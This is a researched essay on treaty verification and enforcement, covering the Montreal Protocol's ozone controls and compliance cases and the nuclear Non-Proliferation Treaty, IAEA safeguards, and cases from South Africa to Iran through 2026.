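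Routine inspections avoid the problem because they don't imply that anyone has cheated. The OPCW planned 210 visits to civilian plants for 2026, and no government had to risk a quarrel to arrange them. But routine inspections cover only sites that a state has declared. A treaty could also require inspections of some undeclared sites every year, chosen at random, so that a visit would no longer amount to an accusation of cheating. States would then have to admit inspectors to their military bases even when nobody had grounds for suspicion, and few have been willing to do that.

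## Ozone-destroying chemicals: the Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, has no inspectors. It needs them less than a weapons treaty does, because the banned gases end up in the air, where scientists can measure them without entering anyone's factories.

The most important of these chemicals were chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs. Manufacturers began using them around 1930 as coolants for refrigerators, because they don't burn and aren't poisonous, and later put them in spray cans, insulating foam and cleaning fluids. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere intact. There, ultraviolet light breaks them apart and frees chlorine, and a single chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light, so a thinner ozone layer means more skin cancer and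 cataracts. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland predicted the damage in 1974. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

Twenty-four states and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and it now has 198 members. They have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. IISD, a research institute that follows environmental negotiations, says the treaty is widely regarded as "the most effective environmental treaty in history". On current projections, ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over Antarctica, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* (2025).

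The size of the Antarctic ozone hole still varies with the weather. ABC News reported that the 2026 hole was the largest in a decade (*Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade*, 2026), but NOAA (2026), the American ocean and atmosphere agency, considers the long-term recovery on track. The next full international assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

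### Cuts that members can speed up

The original treaty only required richer states to halve their production and use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s, and it gave poorer states ten extra years. Scientists soon concluded that this wouldn't be enough.

The members can tighten the limits without negotiating a new treaty. For a chemical already on the list, they can bring its deadlines forward by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority of the richer members and a majority of the poorer ones. The change binds every member, even those that voted against it, and no parliament has to ratify it. In practice the members look for consensus, but a lone objector knows that the others could outvote it. By contrast, a single state can block any change to the rules for Antarctica. In 1990 the members agreed that richer countries would stop using CFCs by 2000, and in 1992 they moved the date to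 1996. Poorer countries had to stop by 2010.

Adding a new group of chemicals takes a formal amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which industry had adopted to replace CFCs. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases. The amendment requires cuts of 80 to 85 per cent, by 2036 for richer states and by 2045 or 2047 for the others. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), almost all members have met their first targets, and world production and consumption peaked in 2023. By October 2026, 175 of the 198 members had ratified the amendment.

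When a member misses a target, the others mostly try to help it catch up. A ten-member committee reviews the figures every state must report, and a state in difficulty can report itself. The committee can recommend aid, a warning or, at worst, the loss of treaty rights, such as the right to trade in the chemicals with other members. In 1995 Russia admitted that it would not meet the 1996 deadline. The members asked it for a timetable and restricted its exports. Foreign donors then paid to close its CFC factories, which stopped production in 2000.

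The weakness of this leniency is that a state could miss its targets on purpose and wait for someone to pay it. The risk was reasonable with Russia because its economy had collapsed and its delay of a few years did limited harm.

### Why the United States would have acted alone

In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency compared the country's expected gains from the Montreal Protocol with those from making the same cuts alone. Barrett, who uses a model of coalitions to explain why such treaties usually attract few members, draws on the agency's figures to show why this one was different. Amounts are in 1985 dollars.

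| | No controls | United States alone | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone lost by 2050 | 15.7% | 10.4% | 1.9% |
| Ozone lost by 2100 | 50% | 49% | 1.2% |
| Benefit to the United States | – | $1,373 billion | $3,575 billion |
| Cost to the United States | – | $21 billion | $21 billion |
| Net gain | – | $1,352 billion | $3,554 billion |

If the United States had acted alone, it would only have delayed the damage, because other countries' emissions would have destroyed almost as much ozone by the end of the century. Even so, that delay would have been worth about 65 times what it cost, so the United States had no incentive to free-ride.

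These estimates are rough. Most of the estimated benefit came from preventing skin cancer deaths over more than a century, so it depended on the value officials put on each life and on their assumption that CFC use would otherwise keep growing. Even if they had overstated the benefit tenfold, acting alone would still have returned more than six dollars for every dollar spent.

The treaty was still worth negotiating, since it more than doubled the American gain at no extra cost. It also protected American manufacturers. The government had already banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, so Congress might well have restricted them even without a treaty, and American firms would then have preferred their foreign competitors to face the same limits.

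The firms that made CFCs mattered a great deal. DuPont, an American company that made about a quarter of the world's supply, had opposed regulation for years. In 1986 it came out in favour of international limits, and in 1988 it promised to stop making CFCs. CFCs brought in only about 2 per cent of its revenue, and it was well placed to sell the replacements. Since the replacements cost more, few customers would buy them while CFCs remained legal.

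The treaty succeeded only partly because substitutes existed, though people often give that as the reason. DuPont had cut back its research on substitutes in the early 1980s, when regulation seemed unlikely, and in 1986 it still needed several years to bring them to market. Chemists knew roughly which compounds might work, but companies invested heavily in them only after governments made it clear that CFCs would be phased out. The electronics industry, which used CFCs to clean circuit boards, had seemed especially hard to convert, but some firms found that they could clean the boards with water or didn't need to clean them at all.

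### How the treaty attracted everyone else

Poorer countries had less reason to join. Many of their people had darker skin, which gives some protection against skin cancer, and many families were about to buy their first refrigerator. These countries also pointed out that richer countries had caused nearly all the damage so far. China and India stayed out at first, and if both had built large CFC industries, they could have undone much of what the participating countries achieved.

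In 1990 the members set up the Multilateral Fund, which pays poorer members' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. Richer states offered $160 million for the first three years, and another $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The money was a side payment, like those that persuaded some states to give up nuclear weapons programmes, and it was tiny compared with the benefit that the Environmental Protection Agency expected for the United States alone. Richer and poorer states have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, so the donors can't dictate how the money is spent.

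The treaty also penalized states that stayed out by restricting trade with them. Members stopped buying CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stopped selling to them in 1993. They later refused to import non-members' refrigerators, car air conditioners and other products containing CFCs. A non-member could avoid these bans only by showing that it was making the same cuts as members.

A trade ban of this kind becomes stronger as more states join. Suppose there are 100 equal states, and each gains 0.3 a year from trading the affected goods with each of the others. A state that gives up CFCs loses 9 more than it gains in protection. The ban stops members from trading these goods with outsiders, who can then trade them only with each other.

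- If 50 other states have joined, joining is worth 50 × 0.3 − 9, or 6. Staying out is worth 49 × 0.3, or 14.7, so the state stays out.
- If 80 have joined, joining is worth 80 × 0.3 − 9, or 15. Staying out is worth 19 × 0.3, or 5.7, so the state joins.

A state does better by joining than by staying out once 65 others have joined. Beyond that point, each new member makes joining more attractive to the rest, and membership by every state is self-enforcing. Below it, members would rather leave. To guard against this, the negotiators provided that the treaty would come into force only when it had been ratified by at least 11 states that together accounted for two-thirds of the world's use of the chemicals. This closed a large market to outsiders from the start.

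The threat was also believable, because refusing to trade with outsiders cost members little and protected their own firms from cheaper competitors.

The fund and the trade ban took effect at about the same time, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. South Korea is useful evidence that the ban mattered, because it joined in 1992 and has not drawn on the fund. It had been expanding its own CFC production and exported many of the goods the ban affected. The Kigali Amendment has a similar ban on trading HFCs with states that haven't ratified it, but it doesn't start until 2033.

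### Secret production of CFC-11

The most serious known violation involved CFC-11, which manufacturers had used mainly to make insulating foam. The treaty had ended nearly all production by 2010, but the gas leaks for decades from old foam in buildings and refrigerators. Scientists therefore expected emissions to decline slowly, but emissions began to rise in 2013.

The first sign of unexpected CFC-11 emissions was that the decline in the amount of the gas in the atmosphere slowed from 0.8 per cent a year to about 0.5 per cent. In 2018 a team led by American government scientists reported that emissions in 2014–2016 had averaged 67,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 3,000. Chipperfield, Hegglin and colleagues (2021), in *Report on the Unexpected Emissions of CFC-11*, put the increase since 2002–2012 at 13,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 5,000.

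Global measurements of the atmosphere can show that someone is cheating, but not who. To locate a source, scientists need a station downwind of it, where they can match sudden rises in the gas with the wind direction. In 2019 a second team used measurements from one such station, Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju, and from a station in Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China.

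Emissions from eastern China had risen by 7,000 tonnes a year, plus or minus 4,000. Chipperfield and colleagues calculate that this explains 60 per cent of the global rise, with a range of 20 to 100 per cent. Few other regions had stations that could have detected a local increase. Several lines of evidence point to new production rather than leaks from old foam.

Before the second study appeared, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, had reported that 18 Chinese companies admitted using CFC-11 in foam because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. Chinese officials inspected more than a thousand firms in 2018 but reported finding only small amounts of CFC-11, far too little to explain the atmospheric measurements. They destroyed some illegal factories, tightened controls on the raw material for CFC-11 and began building their own monitoring network. In 2020 a court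 in Zhejiang province sentenced the owner of a foam company to ten months in prison after the company had used about 850 tonnes of the gas.

Global CFC-11 emissions fell by 18,000 tonnes (±6,000) in 2019, returning to their 2008–2012 level. Emissions from eastern China were 10,000 tonnes a year (±3,000) lower than in 2014–2017. Exposure probably did a lot to end the cheating, but eastern China's emissions of CFC-12, which factories often make in the same process as CFC-11, had already dropped suddenly around 2016. Some of the illegal production may therefore have stopped before anyone outside China noticed it.

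The other members imposed no penalty on China. Publicity seems to have been enough, perhaps because the violators were private firms and the government gained little by protecting them. If the government had ordered the production, as the Soviet government ordered its germ-weapons programme, it would have had much more reason to hide the evidence.

The illegal production went undetected for about five years, and it took another year to trace the source of much of the gas. By 2019 it had added between 120,000 and 440,000 tonnes to emissions. Chipperfield and colleagues estimate that this will delay the recovery of the ozone layer by 0.4 to 1.3 years worldwide and by 0.5 to 3.1 years over Antarctica. More of the gas is probably still in foam and will escape later.

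### The exemption for raw materials

A legal exemption may do more harm than the illegal CFC-11. The treaty doesn't limit ozone-destroying chemicals that factories use as feedstocks (raw materials for making other chemicals). When members agreed to the exemption, experts estimated that only about 0.5 per cent would leak, and they expected feedstock use to shrink.

*Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* (Reimann, Western and colleagues, 2026) found that neither expectation was right. Use of these feedstocks rose by 163 per cent between 2000 and 2024. About 3.6 per cent typically escapes: 2.5 per cent during production, 0.5 per cent during distribution and 0.6 per cent when factories turn the feedstock into something else. For carbon tetrachloride, one of the most important feedstocks, the figure is 4.3 per cent. Some of the growth comes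 from efforts to protect the atmosphere, because manufacturers use carbon tetrachloride to make the gases replacing HFCs. Another feedstock goes into a plastic used in electric car batteries.

Reimann and colleagues project when the chlorine and bromine that destroy ozone will return to their 1980 level over the middle latitudes:

- If leakage continues at the present rates, this will happen in 2073.
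- If factories had cut leakage to 0.5 per cent from 2024, it would have happened in 2066.
- If they had stopped all leakage from 2024, it would have happened in 2065.

The exemption could therefore delay recovery by about seven years (range six to eleven). The range is wide because nobody knows how much feedstock industry will use decades from now. Almost all of the delay would disappear if factories met the standard that experts once assumed they met, so members could avoid most of it without banning feedstocks.

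The exemption also makes cheating easier to hide. Carbon tetrachloride is a raw material for CFC-11, so a factory that legally makes it for one customer can sell some to an illegal producer. Observers can't tell from the chemical itself whether its use is permitted.

### The missing HFC-23

The members also can't explain a discrepancy involving HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The Kigali Amendment requires factories to destroy HFC-23 as far as practicable. Over a century, a tonne of it warms the climate about as much as 14,800 tonnes of carbon dioxide.

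*Report of the Scientific Assessment Panel in response to Decision XXXVI/3* (Montzka, Burkholder and colleagues, 2025) estimates from measurements of the air that the world emitted 14,200 tonnes of HFC-23 in 2023, give or take 700. Countries' reports leave out 11,400 to 12,800 tonnes of this, or 80 to 90 per cent. These unreported emissions are equivalent to roughly 170 million to 190 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year.

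Eastern China alone emitted an estimated 5,600 tonnes, plus or minus 700, while China reported 900 for the whole country. This difference explains about 40 per cent of the gap. Scientists can't locate most of the rest because regional measurements cover less than half of global emissions. India, Russia and the United States are among the countries for which they have no recent estimates.

For 20 years before 2015, reported emissions of HFC-23 closely matched measurements. For part of that time, a United Nations scheme let factories in poorer countries earn carbon credits for destroying the gas, and verified that they had done so. The gap opened after the market for those credits had collapsed, just as a few countries began reporting that they were destroying much more HFC-23. Montzka and colleagues have not found the cause. They consider it possible that factories destroyed less than their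 governments reported, that there is an unknown source, or that a known source emits more than expected.

HFC-23 was one of the more contentious subjects when the members met in 2025, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 3–7 November 2025* (2025). They discussed it again in Kigali in November 2026 and agreed to ask scientists for more analysis and to encourage countries to share measurements voluntarily. They did not require any country to explain the gap or to admit outside inspectors.

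The members also discussed new monitoring stations, especially in the Global South, but couldn't agree on the terms for countries that might host them. EIA's *An urgent need to reduce emissions* says such talks had already gone on for several years by the 2025 meeting. The existing network is shrinking. In September 2026 the World Meteorological Organization warned that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026). A proposal to improve licensing, reporting and action against illegal trade also failed in Kigali, though talks on it will continue in 2027.

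The parties agreed to give the Multilateral Fund $695 million for 2027–2029, of which $360 million is new money and the rest is left over from earlier years. allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) reported that an expert panel had estimated the need at between $1.230 billion and $1.692 billion. The Ozone Secretariat considers the agreed sum adequate. If it isn't, poorer members will have less reason to meet the later, harder HFC targets.

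### Why weapons are harder to give up

The ozone treaty is good evidence that nearly every state will accept costly limits without a world enforcer. It belongs on the second step of the scale because only its members enforce it, through trade and money. But those members had several advantages that rivals negotiating over a weapon usually lack.

Harm from CFCs builds up gradually. The unexpected emissions of CFC-11 added about 13,000 tonnes a year, or about 4 per cent of the roughly 350,000 tonnes the world released each year in the late 1980s. This violation stayed hidden for five years and delayed the ozone layer's recovery by about a year. By contrast, a state that hid 4 per cent of a large nuclear arsenal would still have enough warheads to destroy many cities.

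Monitoring also posed unusually little risk to military secrets. A scientist who samples the air on a Korean island learns very little about Chinese defences, so states had less reason to fear these checks than inspections inside a military base. Even so, they still find it hard to agree on new monitoring stations.

Most important, no state could use CFCs to defeat a rival. A state that kept making them while others stopped would have cheaper refrigerators and foam, but its neighbours would have no reason to fear an attack. The United States could therefore expect to gain from acting alone, whereas a state that gives up a decisive weapon alone may put its survival at risk.

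Armed forces depended on one group of ozone-destroying chemicals, the halons, which put out fires in tanks and aircraft without harming the crew. The treaty ended new production of halons in richer countries in 1994 but let armed forces keep using existing and recycled stocks, and some still use them.

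## Nuclear weapons: stopping their spread to more states

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters that there might be ten by 1970, and that an American president in the 1970s might have to face 15, 20 or 25 (Kennedy, *The President's News Conference*, 1963). His earlier warning that 10, 15 or 20 countries would be capable of building the bomb by the end of 1964, which appears in the Carnegie Endowment's *JFK on Nuclear Weapons and Non-Proliferation* (2003), was also wrong.

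Nine countries have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. In more than sixty years, only six countries have joined the original four, and one of them, South Africa, gave up its bombs.

Most governments that considered building nuclear weapons stopped before acquiring them. Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, counts about 31 countries that at least explored a weapons programme. Of these, 16 or 17 launched one (two published summaries of the paper differ) and ten acquired weapons they could deliver. Many of those that stopped had the means. About 30 countries have at some time run plants that enrich uranium or separate plutonium, the hardest part of making a bomb.

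But the gap between Kennedy's fear and the outcome doesn't measure how much any treaty achieved. Kennedy was arguing for a ban on nuclear tests and describing what might happen without one. He was also counting countries that could build the bomb, including some that never much wanted it.

### What the 1968 treaty asks of each side

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in July 1968 and came into force in March 1970. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states, which are the countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China. Every other member joins as a country without nuclear weapons. Their bargain has three parts:

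- The five may not give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries to build them, and the others may not make or acquire them.
- The others keep the right to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, but they must accept inspections to show that they aren't turning it to weapons.
- All members promise to negotiate in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. (The limits that Washington and Moscow later accepted on their own arsenals came from separate agreements.)

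A member may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk. The treaty was originally set to last 25 years, but in 1995 the members extended it indefinitely.

This is an unequal bargain, but a country without the bomb can still gain from it. It usually has most to fear from a neighbour's bomb, and it has less need for its own if it can trust the neighbour not to build one. A treaty can provide that assurance only if the worrying neighbours join, and at first many didn't. France and China stayed out until 1992. Argentina, Brazil, India, Israel, Pakistan and South Africa also declined to join, and some of them had active weapons programmes. Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* likens the treaty in its early years to a white picket fence. Today India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan are the only countries that have never joined,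 and North Korea is the only one that has left.

### How inspectors keep count of bomb material

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna checks compliance through a system called safeguards, which works like an audit. Each country declares its nuclear material and keeps accounts of it. Inspectors compare the accounts with their own measurements, and use cameras and seals to watch the material between visits. For each plant they calculate:

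material unaccounted for = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

If the answer is well above the likely measurement error, some material may have gone missing. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms of plutonium, or highly enriched uranium containing 25 kilograms of uranium-235, as roughly enough for one bomb. If a large plant separates 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent, 80 kilograms could disappear within the margin of error, enough for ten bombs. Inspectors at such plants therefore depend heavily on cameras and on being there all the time.

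For two decades inspectors mostly checked only what countries had declared, and Iraq took advantage of this. Iraq belonged to the treaty, and inspectors found nothing wrong at its declared reactors. Meanwhile it was running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same site. Inspectors learned how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War.

In 1997 the IAEA's board approved the Additional Protocol, which gives the agency wider powers in countries that adopt it. These countries must also declare their uranium mines, centrifuge workshops and nuclear research, and must open more places to inspectors at a day's notice or less. Inspectors can wipe surfaces for dust, since a few particles of enriched uranium may reveal work that ended years earlier. Adoption is voluntary, and more than 140 countries have brought the protocol into force. Iran applied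 it for some years without ratifying it and stopped in 2021.

Breakout time for uranium usually means the time a country would need to produce enough weapons-grade material (about 90 per cent uranium-235) for one bomb. It depends on the country's centrifuges and how far it has already enriched its stock. Natural uranium has about 139 atoms of uranium-238 for every atom of uranium-235, power-station fuel enriched to 5 per cent has 19, and uranium at 60 per cent has fewer than one. Most of the work of removing uranium-238 therefore comes early. A country with a sufficient stock at 5 per cent has done roughly three-quarters of the work needed to reach weapons grade, and one with a stock at 60 per cent has done all but 1 or 2 per cent.

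The 2015 agreement between Iran and six powers used this arithmetic. It limited Iran's uranium and centrifuges so that breakout would take about a year, and it gave inspectors daily access to the enrichment plants. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. By May 2025 American defence intelligence thought breakout would probably take less than a week. According to PBS, the IAEA's guidelines call for inspectors to verify highly enriched material every month, so a country that fast could enrich enough uranium for a bomb between two visits. Building the bomb might take months or longer, but the country could do that in a workshop, which is much harder to find than an enrichment plant.

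### South Africa, Ukraine and North Korea

South Africa is the only country that has built its own nuclear weapons and then given them all up. In 1977 a Soviet satellite spotted it preparing a test site in the Kalahari desert. The Soviet Union told the United States, and Western governments pressed South Africa until it abandoned the test, but it went on to build six bombs in secret.

F. W. de Klerk, who became South Africa's president in 1989, had the bombs dismantled, joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991 and disclosed the bombs publicly in 1993. By then Cuban troops were leaving Angola and Soviet influence was shrinking, so the bombs had lost most of their purpose. De Klerk also wanted to end South Africa's isolation, and his government may not have wanted to hand nuclear weapons to a black majority government. IAEA inspectors went through years of production records and found no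 sign that any bomb material was missing. The South African government wanted the inspectors to believe it and cooperated fully, which Iraq's government never did with inspectors there.

Ukraine inherited thousands of warheads when the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, including about 1,900 that could have reached the United States. Moscow held the launch codes, but Ukraine had a large missile industry and might have gained control of the weapons in time. Under a deal with Washington and Moscow, Ukraine sent the warheads to Russia, and the last ones left in 1996. In return it received side payments in the form of fuel for its power stations and American money to help dismantle the missiles. In the Budapest Memorandum of 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain also promised to respect Ukraine's borders, but none of them promised to defend it. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full-scale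 invasion in 2022.

Keeping the warheads might not have prevented Russia's attack. Ukraine would have had to pay for them during an economic collapse, with both Russia and the United States opposed. But other governments can see that Ukraine received modest compensation for giving them up, and that Russia, one of its guarantors, later attacked it.

Inspectors found evidence that North Korea was cheating, but other states failed to stop it from building nuclear weapons. North Korea joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and let inspectors in in 1992. Their samples soon showed that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. When they asked to see two more sites, it announced that it would leave the treaty, then suspended its withdrawal. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel oil and two power reactors. That deal collapsed in 2002, after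 the United States accused it of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. It may now have about 50 nuclear weapons.

The United States had considered bombing North Korea's plutonium plant in 1994. But North Korean artillery could reach Seoul, and a strike might have started a war that killed enormous numbers of people. China never wanted to put enough pressure on North Korea to bring down its government. The violation was detected early enough for other states to act, but no great power was willing to accept the risks of stopping it.

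### Iran under inspection and under attack

On 12 June 2025, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations by 19 votes to 3, with 11 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* Iran had failed for years to cooperate fully over nuclear material at undeclared sites. Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites the next day, while inspectors were still working in the country. Western officials suspect Iran had a secret weapons programme until 2003, while Iran insists its work has always been peaceful.

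On the day of the vote, Iran also told the agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that inspectors planned to visit on 13 June, but the bombing began that day and they still haven't seen the plant. The agency doesn't know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material.

The United States joined the attack, and the strikes destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be running. Britain, France and Germany then brought back United Nations sanctions through a procedure in the 2015 agreement that no state could block, and the sanctions took effect again on 28 September 2025, as the Arms Control Association explains. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and nuclear sites came under attack again, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges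 Iran to grant access* (2026).

The IAEA estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent when the bombing started. This contains about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for ten bombs at 25 kilograms each. Most of it is probably near Isfahan, according to Ynet's *Five months into US-Israeli strike campaign, Iran's nuclear program remains a threat*, but inspectors have not been able to check since June 2025. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the only inspections in the latest quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power station.

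In September 2026 the IAEA's board reported Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Twenty-three of its 35 members voted in favour, and China, Russia and Niger voted against. New penalties are unlikely because China and Russia can veto them, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *U.N. nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the U.N. Security Council* (2026). Iran's ambassador said the fighting had made safe access "materially impossible". In November the United States, Britain, France and Germany replied that no technical reason prevented inspectors from returning.

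Iran may also leave the treaty, as North Korea did. In September, lawmakers submitted a bill to withdraw, according to PressTV's *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026), and members of parliament were still debating withdrawal two months later (Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT*, 2026).

The attacks set back Iran's enrichment but also deprived other governments of most of their information about it. Inspectors are supposed to measure the enriched uranium every month but have not seen it for about 17 months. Ellie Geranmayeh, an Iran specialist quoted by Ynet, thinks the capability is "largely still there". If so, it is much clearer that the detection lag has grown than that the breakout time has.

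Other governments could draw opposite lessons from the war. *Issues of Iran's Highly Enriched Uranium* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM, argues that the war seems to show the folly of staying close to a bomb without building one. A government that agrees might stay well away from being able to build a bomb. Or it might notice that nobody has bombed North Korea, and try to build one quickly and in secret.

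### Two superpowers as enforcers

The main objection to using this case as an example of restraint without an enforcer is that the United States and the Soviet Union both acted as enforcers for much of the time. They wrote most of the treaty together, and they bribed and threatened some of their allies into signing it.

In *Strategies of Inhibition*, the historian Francis Gavin (2015) argues that preventing the spread of nuclear weapons has been a main goal of American foreign policy since 1945, alongside containing rivals and opening up trade. The United States has pursued this goal with treaties, alliances, promises of protection, sanctions and preventive attack. It has used these tools on friends as well as enemies, mainly to protect itself from nuclear attack and keep its freedom of action.

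South Korea started a weapons programme in the early 1970s, when it feared that American troops would leave. The United States threatened its loans and the alliance, and in 1976 South Korea cancelled the purchase of a French plant for separating plutonium. In 1988 a Taiwanese nuclear official who had been spying for the CIA fled to the United States, which then made Taiwan shut down its largest research reactor. Both countries found it very hard to refuse because they depended on American protection.

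Miller (2014) argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* that sanctions work mainly as a threat, by deterring governments from starting nuclear weapons programmes. Since the late 1970s, when American laws made the threat credible, governments with much to lose have mostly not started programmes. Those that did start were isolated regimes that sanctions could hardly hurt. Sanctions have a poor reputation because North Korea, Iran and Pakistan all carried on in spite of them, but these cases leave out the governments that the threat deterred. If the threat deterred 17 of 20 tempted governments and sanctions then failed to stop the other three, every sanction actually imposed would have failed, even though the threat had prevented 17 programmes. Miller finds support for this argument in data on countries from 1950 to 2000 and in the South Korean and Taiwanese cases.

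However, pressure could not have held back every state. Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, use a game-theoretic model to combine two popular views of the treaty, as a fair bargain and as a cartel of powerful states. In their model, the superpowers have to coerce a few determined states, because otherwise the rest could not trust the bargain. This works only if most states comply willingly, since the superpowers could not coerce dozens of governments. The superpowers also have to act together, because neither wants to discipline its own allies while the other lets its allies arm.

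They had reason to cooperate despite their rivalry. In Coe and Vaynman's account, France and China had both become more troublesome allies once they had the bomb, and neither superpower wanted more like them. The superpowers also controlled much of the supply of nuclear technology. Gheorghe (2019), in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market*, argues that the spread of the bomb depends largely on competition between suppliers, and that Washington and Moscow closed off one route to it by limiting that competition. Uranium and plutonium are hard to make, which gave them something to control. (Whether advanced computer chips could serve the same purpose for AI is a separate question.)

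The historian Leopoldo Nuti, a contributor to Maddux and Macdonald's *Article Review Forum 68* (2017), doubts that the superpowers cared so consistently about stopping the spread. In the late 1950s the United States was sharing nuclear weapons with its European allies, sometimes with alarmingly weak control over them. Nuti thinks Washington changed course mainly because the Soviet Union could now strike American cities, which made it urgent to avoid a war. Moscow's chief worry was a West German bomb, not trouble with China.

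American policy also had large exceptions. The United States came to tolerate Israel's bomb, as long as Israel neither tested nor announced it. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the United States needed Pakistan's help, and President Carter's defence secretary said of the Pakistani nuclear programme that "we will now set that aside for the time being". Enforcers that have other interests apply the rules selectively, and a world authority might well do so too.

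### Reasons to stop that nobody imposed

Other researchers put more weight on what happens inside countries. The political scientist Etel Solingen argued in *Nuclear Logics* (2007) that leaders who depend on trade and foreign investment for their political survival tend to avoid the bomb because it would drive away both, while leaders who rely on closed economies have less to lose. Jacques Hymans argued in *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006) that few leaders truly want the bomb, because such a drastic choice takes an unusual mixture of fear and national pride. Norms may matter too. In the 1950s many Swedish officers and politicians considered the bomb a normal weapon for a modern army, but by the late 1960s it had come to be seen as something respectable small countries did without.

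Sweden had no alliance that Washington could threaten to end. Its government dropped the idea after years of argument, partly because the ruling Social Democrats were divided and partly because the bomb would have eaten into the budget for other weapons. (Swedish planners also quietly expected American help in a war, so the superpowers weren't wholly absent even here.)

Argentina and Brazil are better evidence that rivals can manage this themselves. Both had secretly built enrichment plants under military rule, and neither had joined the treaty. After civilians returned to power, the presidents toured each other's nuclear sites, and in 1991 the two countries set up a joint agency that still inspects both. American pressure and export limits made their programmes slower and costlier, but the two countries designed the arrangement and run it.

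These explanations are easier to combine than the debate over them suggests. Miller's theory already includes domestic politics, since a government that depends on trade is both less interested in the bomb and more vulnerable to sanctions. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, one reviewer praised his later book for also considering norms and bureaucracies. But this overlap makes it very hard to say how many countries would have stopped without American pressure. South Korea and Taiwan probably would have continued, while Sweden and many countries that never got beyond a study probably would have stopped anyway.

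This case belongs mostly on the third step of the centralisation scale, where a few great powers make the rest comply. The treaty and its inspectors belong on the second step, and Argentina and Brazil held back with little more than arrangements of that kind. No world authority was involved. The superpowers were enemies and could not compel each other, but they still worked together to restrain other states. They could not stop every determined state, and India, Israel, Pakistan and North Korea all acquired nuclear weapons.

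A system that depends on great powers is vulnerable when they fall out. The Quincy Institute argued in January 2026 that Russia and China now obstruct sanctions they once supported. In 2024, for example, Russia vetoed the renewal of the United Nations panel that monitored sanctions on North Korea, which was supplying Russia with shells for the war in Ukraine. The United States could also weaken the system. Bell and colleagues (2023) trace the success of American policy to the country's power and to agreement between its political parties, which made its promises believable. But a new president left the 2015 deal with Iran less than three years after it was reached.

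### The 2026 review conference

Every five years or so, the treaty's members meet to review how well it is working. The latest conference ended in New York on 22 May 2026 without an agreed outcome, the third in a row to do so, as the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes.

Disputes over Iran began on the first day, when the United States objected to the country becoming one of the conference's 35 largely ceremonial vice-presidents. Four weeks later, the final draft still said that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. According to diplomats, the United States insisted on language faulting Iran. Iran refused, and complained that the draft had lost an earlier passage condemning the attacks on its safeguarded sites. The conference's chair, the Vietnamese diplomat Do Hung Viet, concluded that there was no consensus and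 never put the text forward. He called a third failure "disastrous for this regime".

The earlier failures had similar causes. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station, and in 2015 the United States blocked a proposal for a conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) argues that a single regional issue caused the deadlock each time, and that these conferences should stop focusing on such issues. Members also have deeper disagreements. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) found them still at odds over disarmament, inspections and peaceful nuclear energy.

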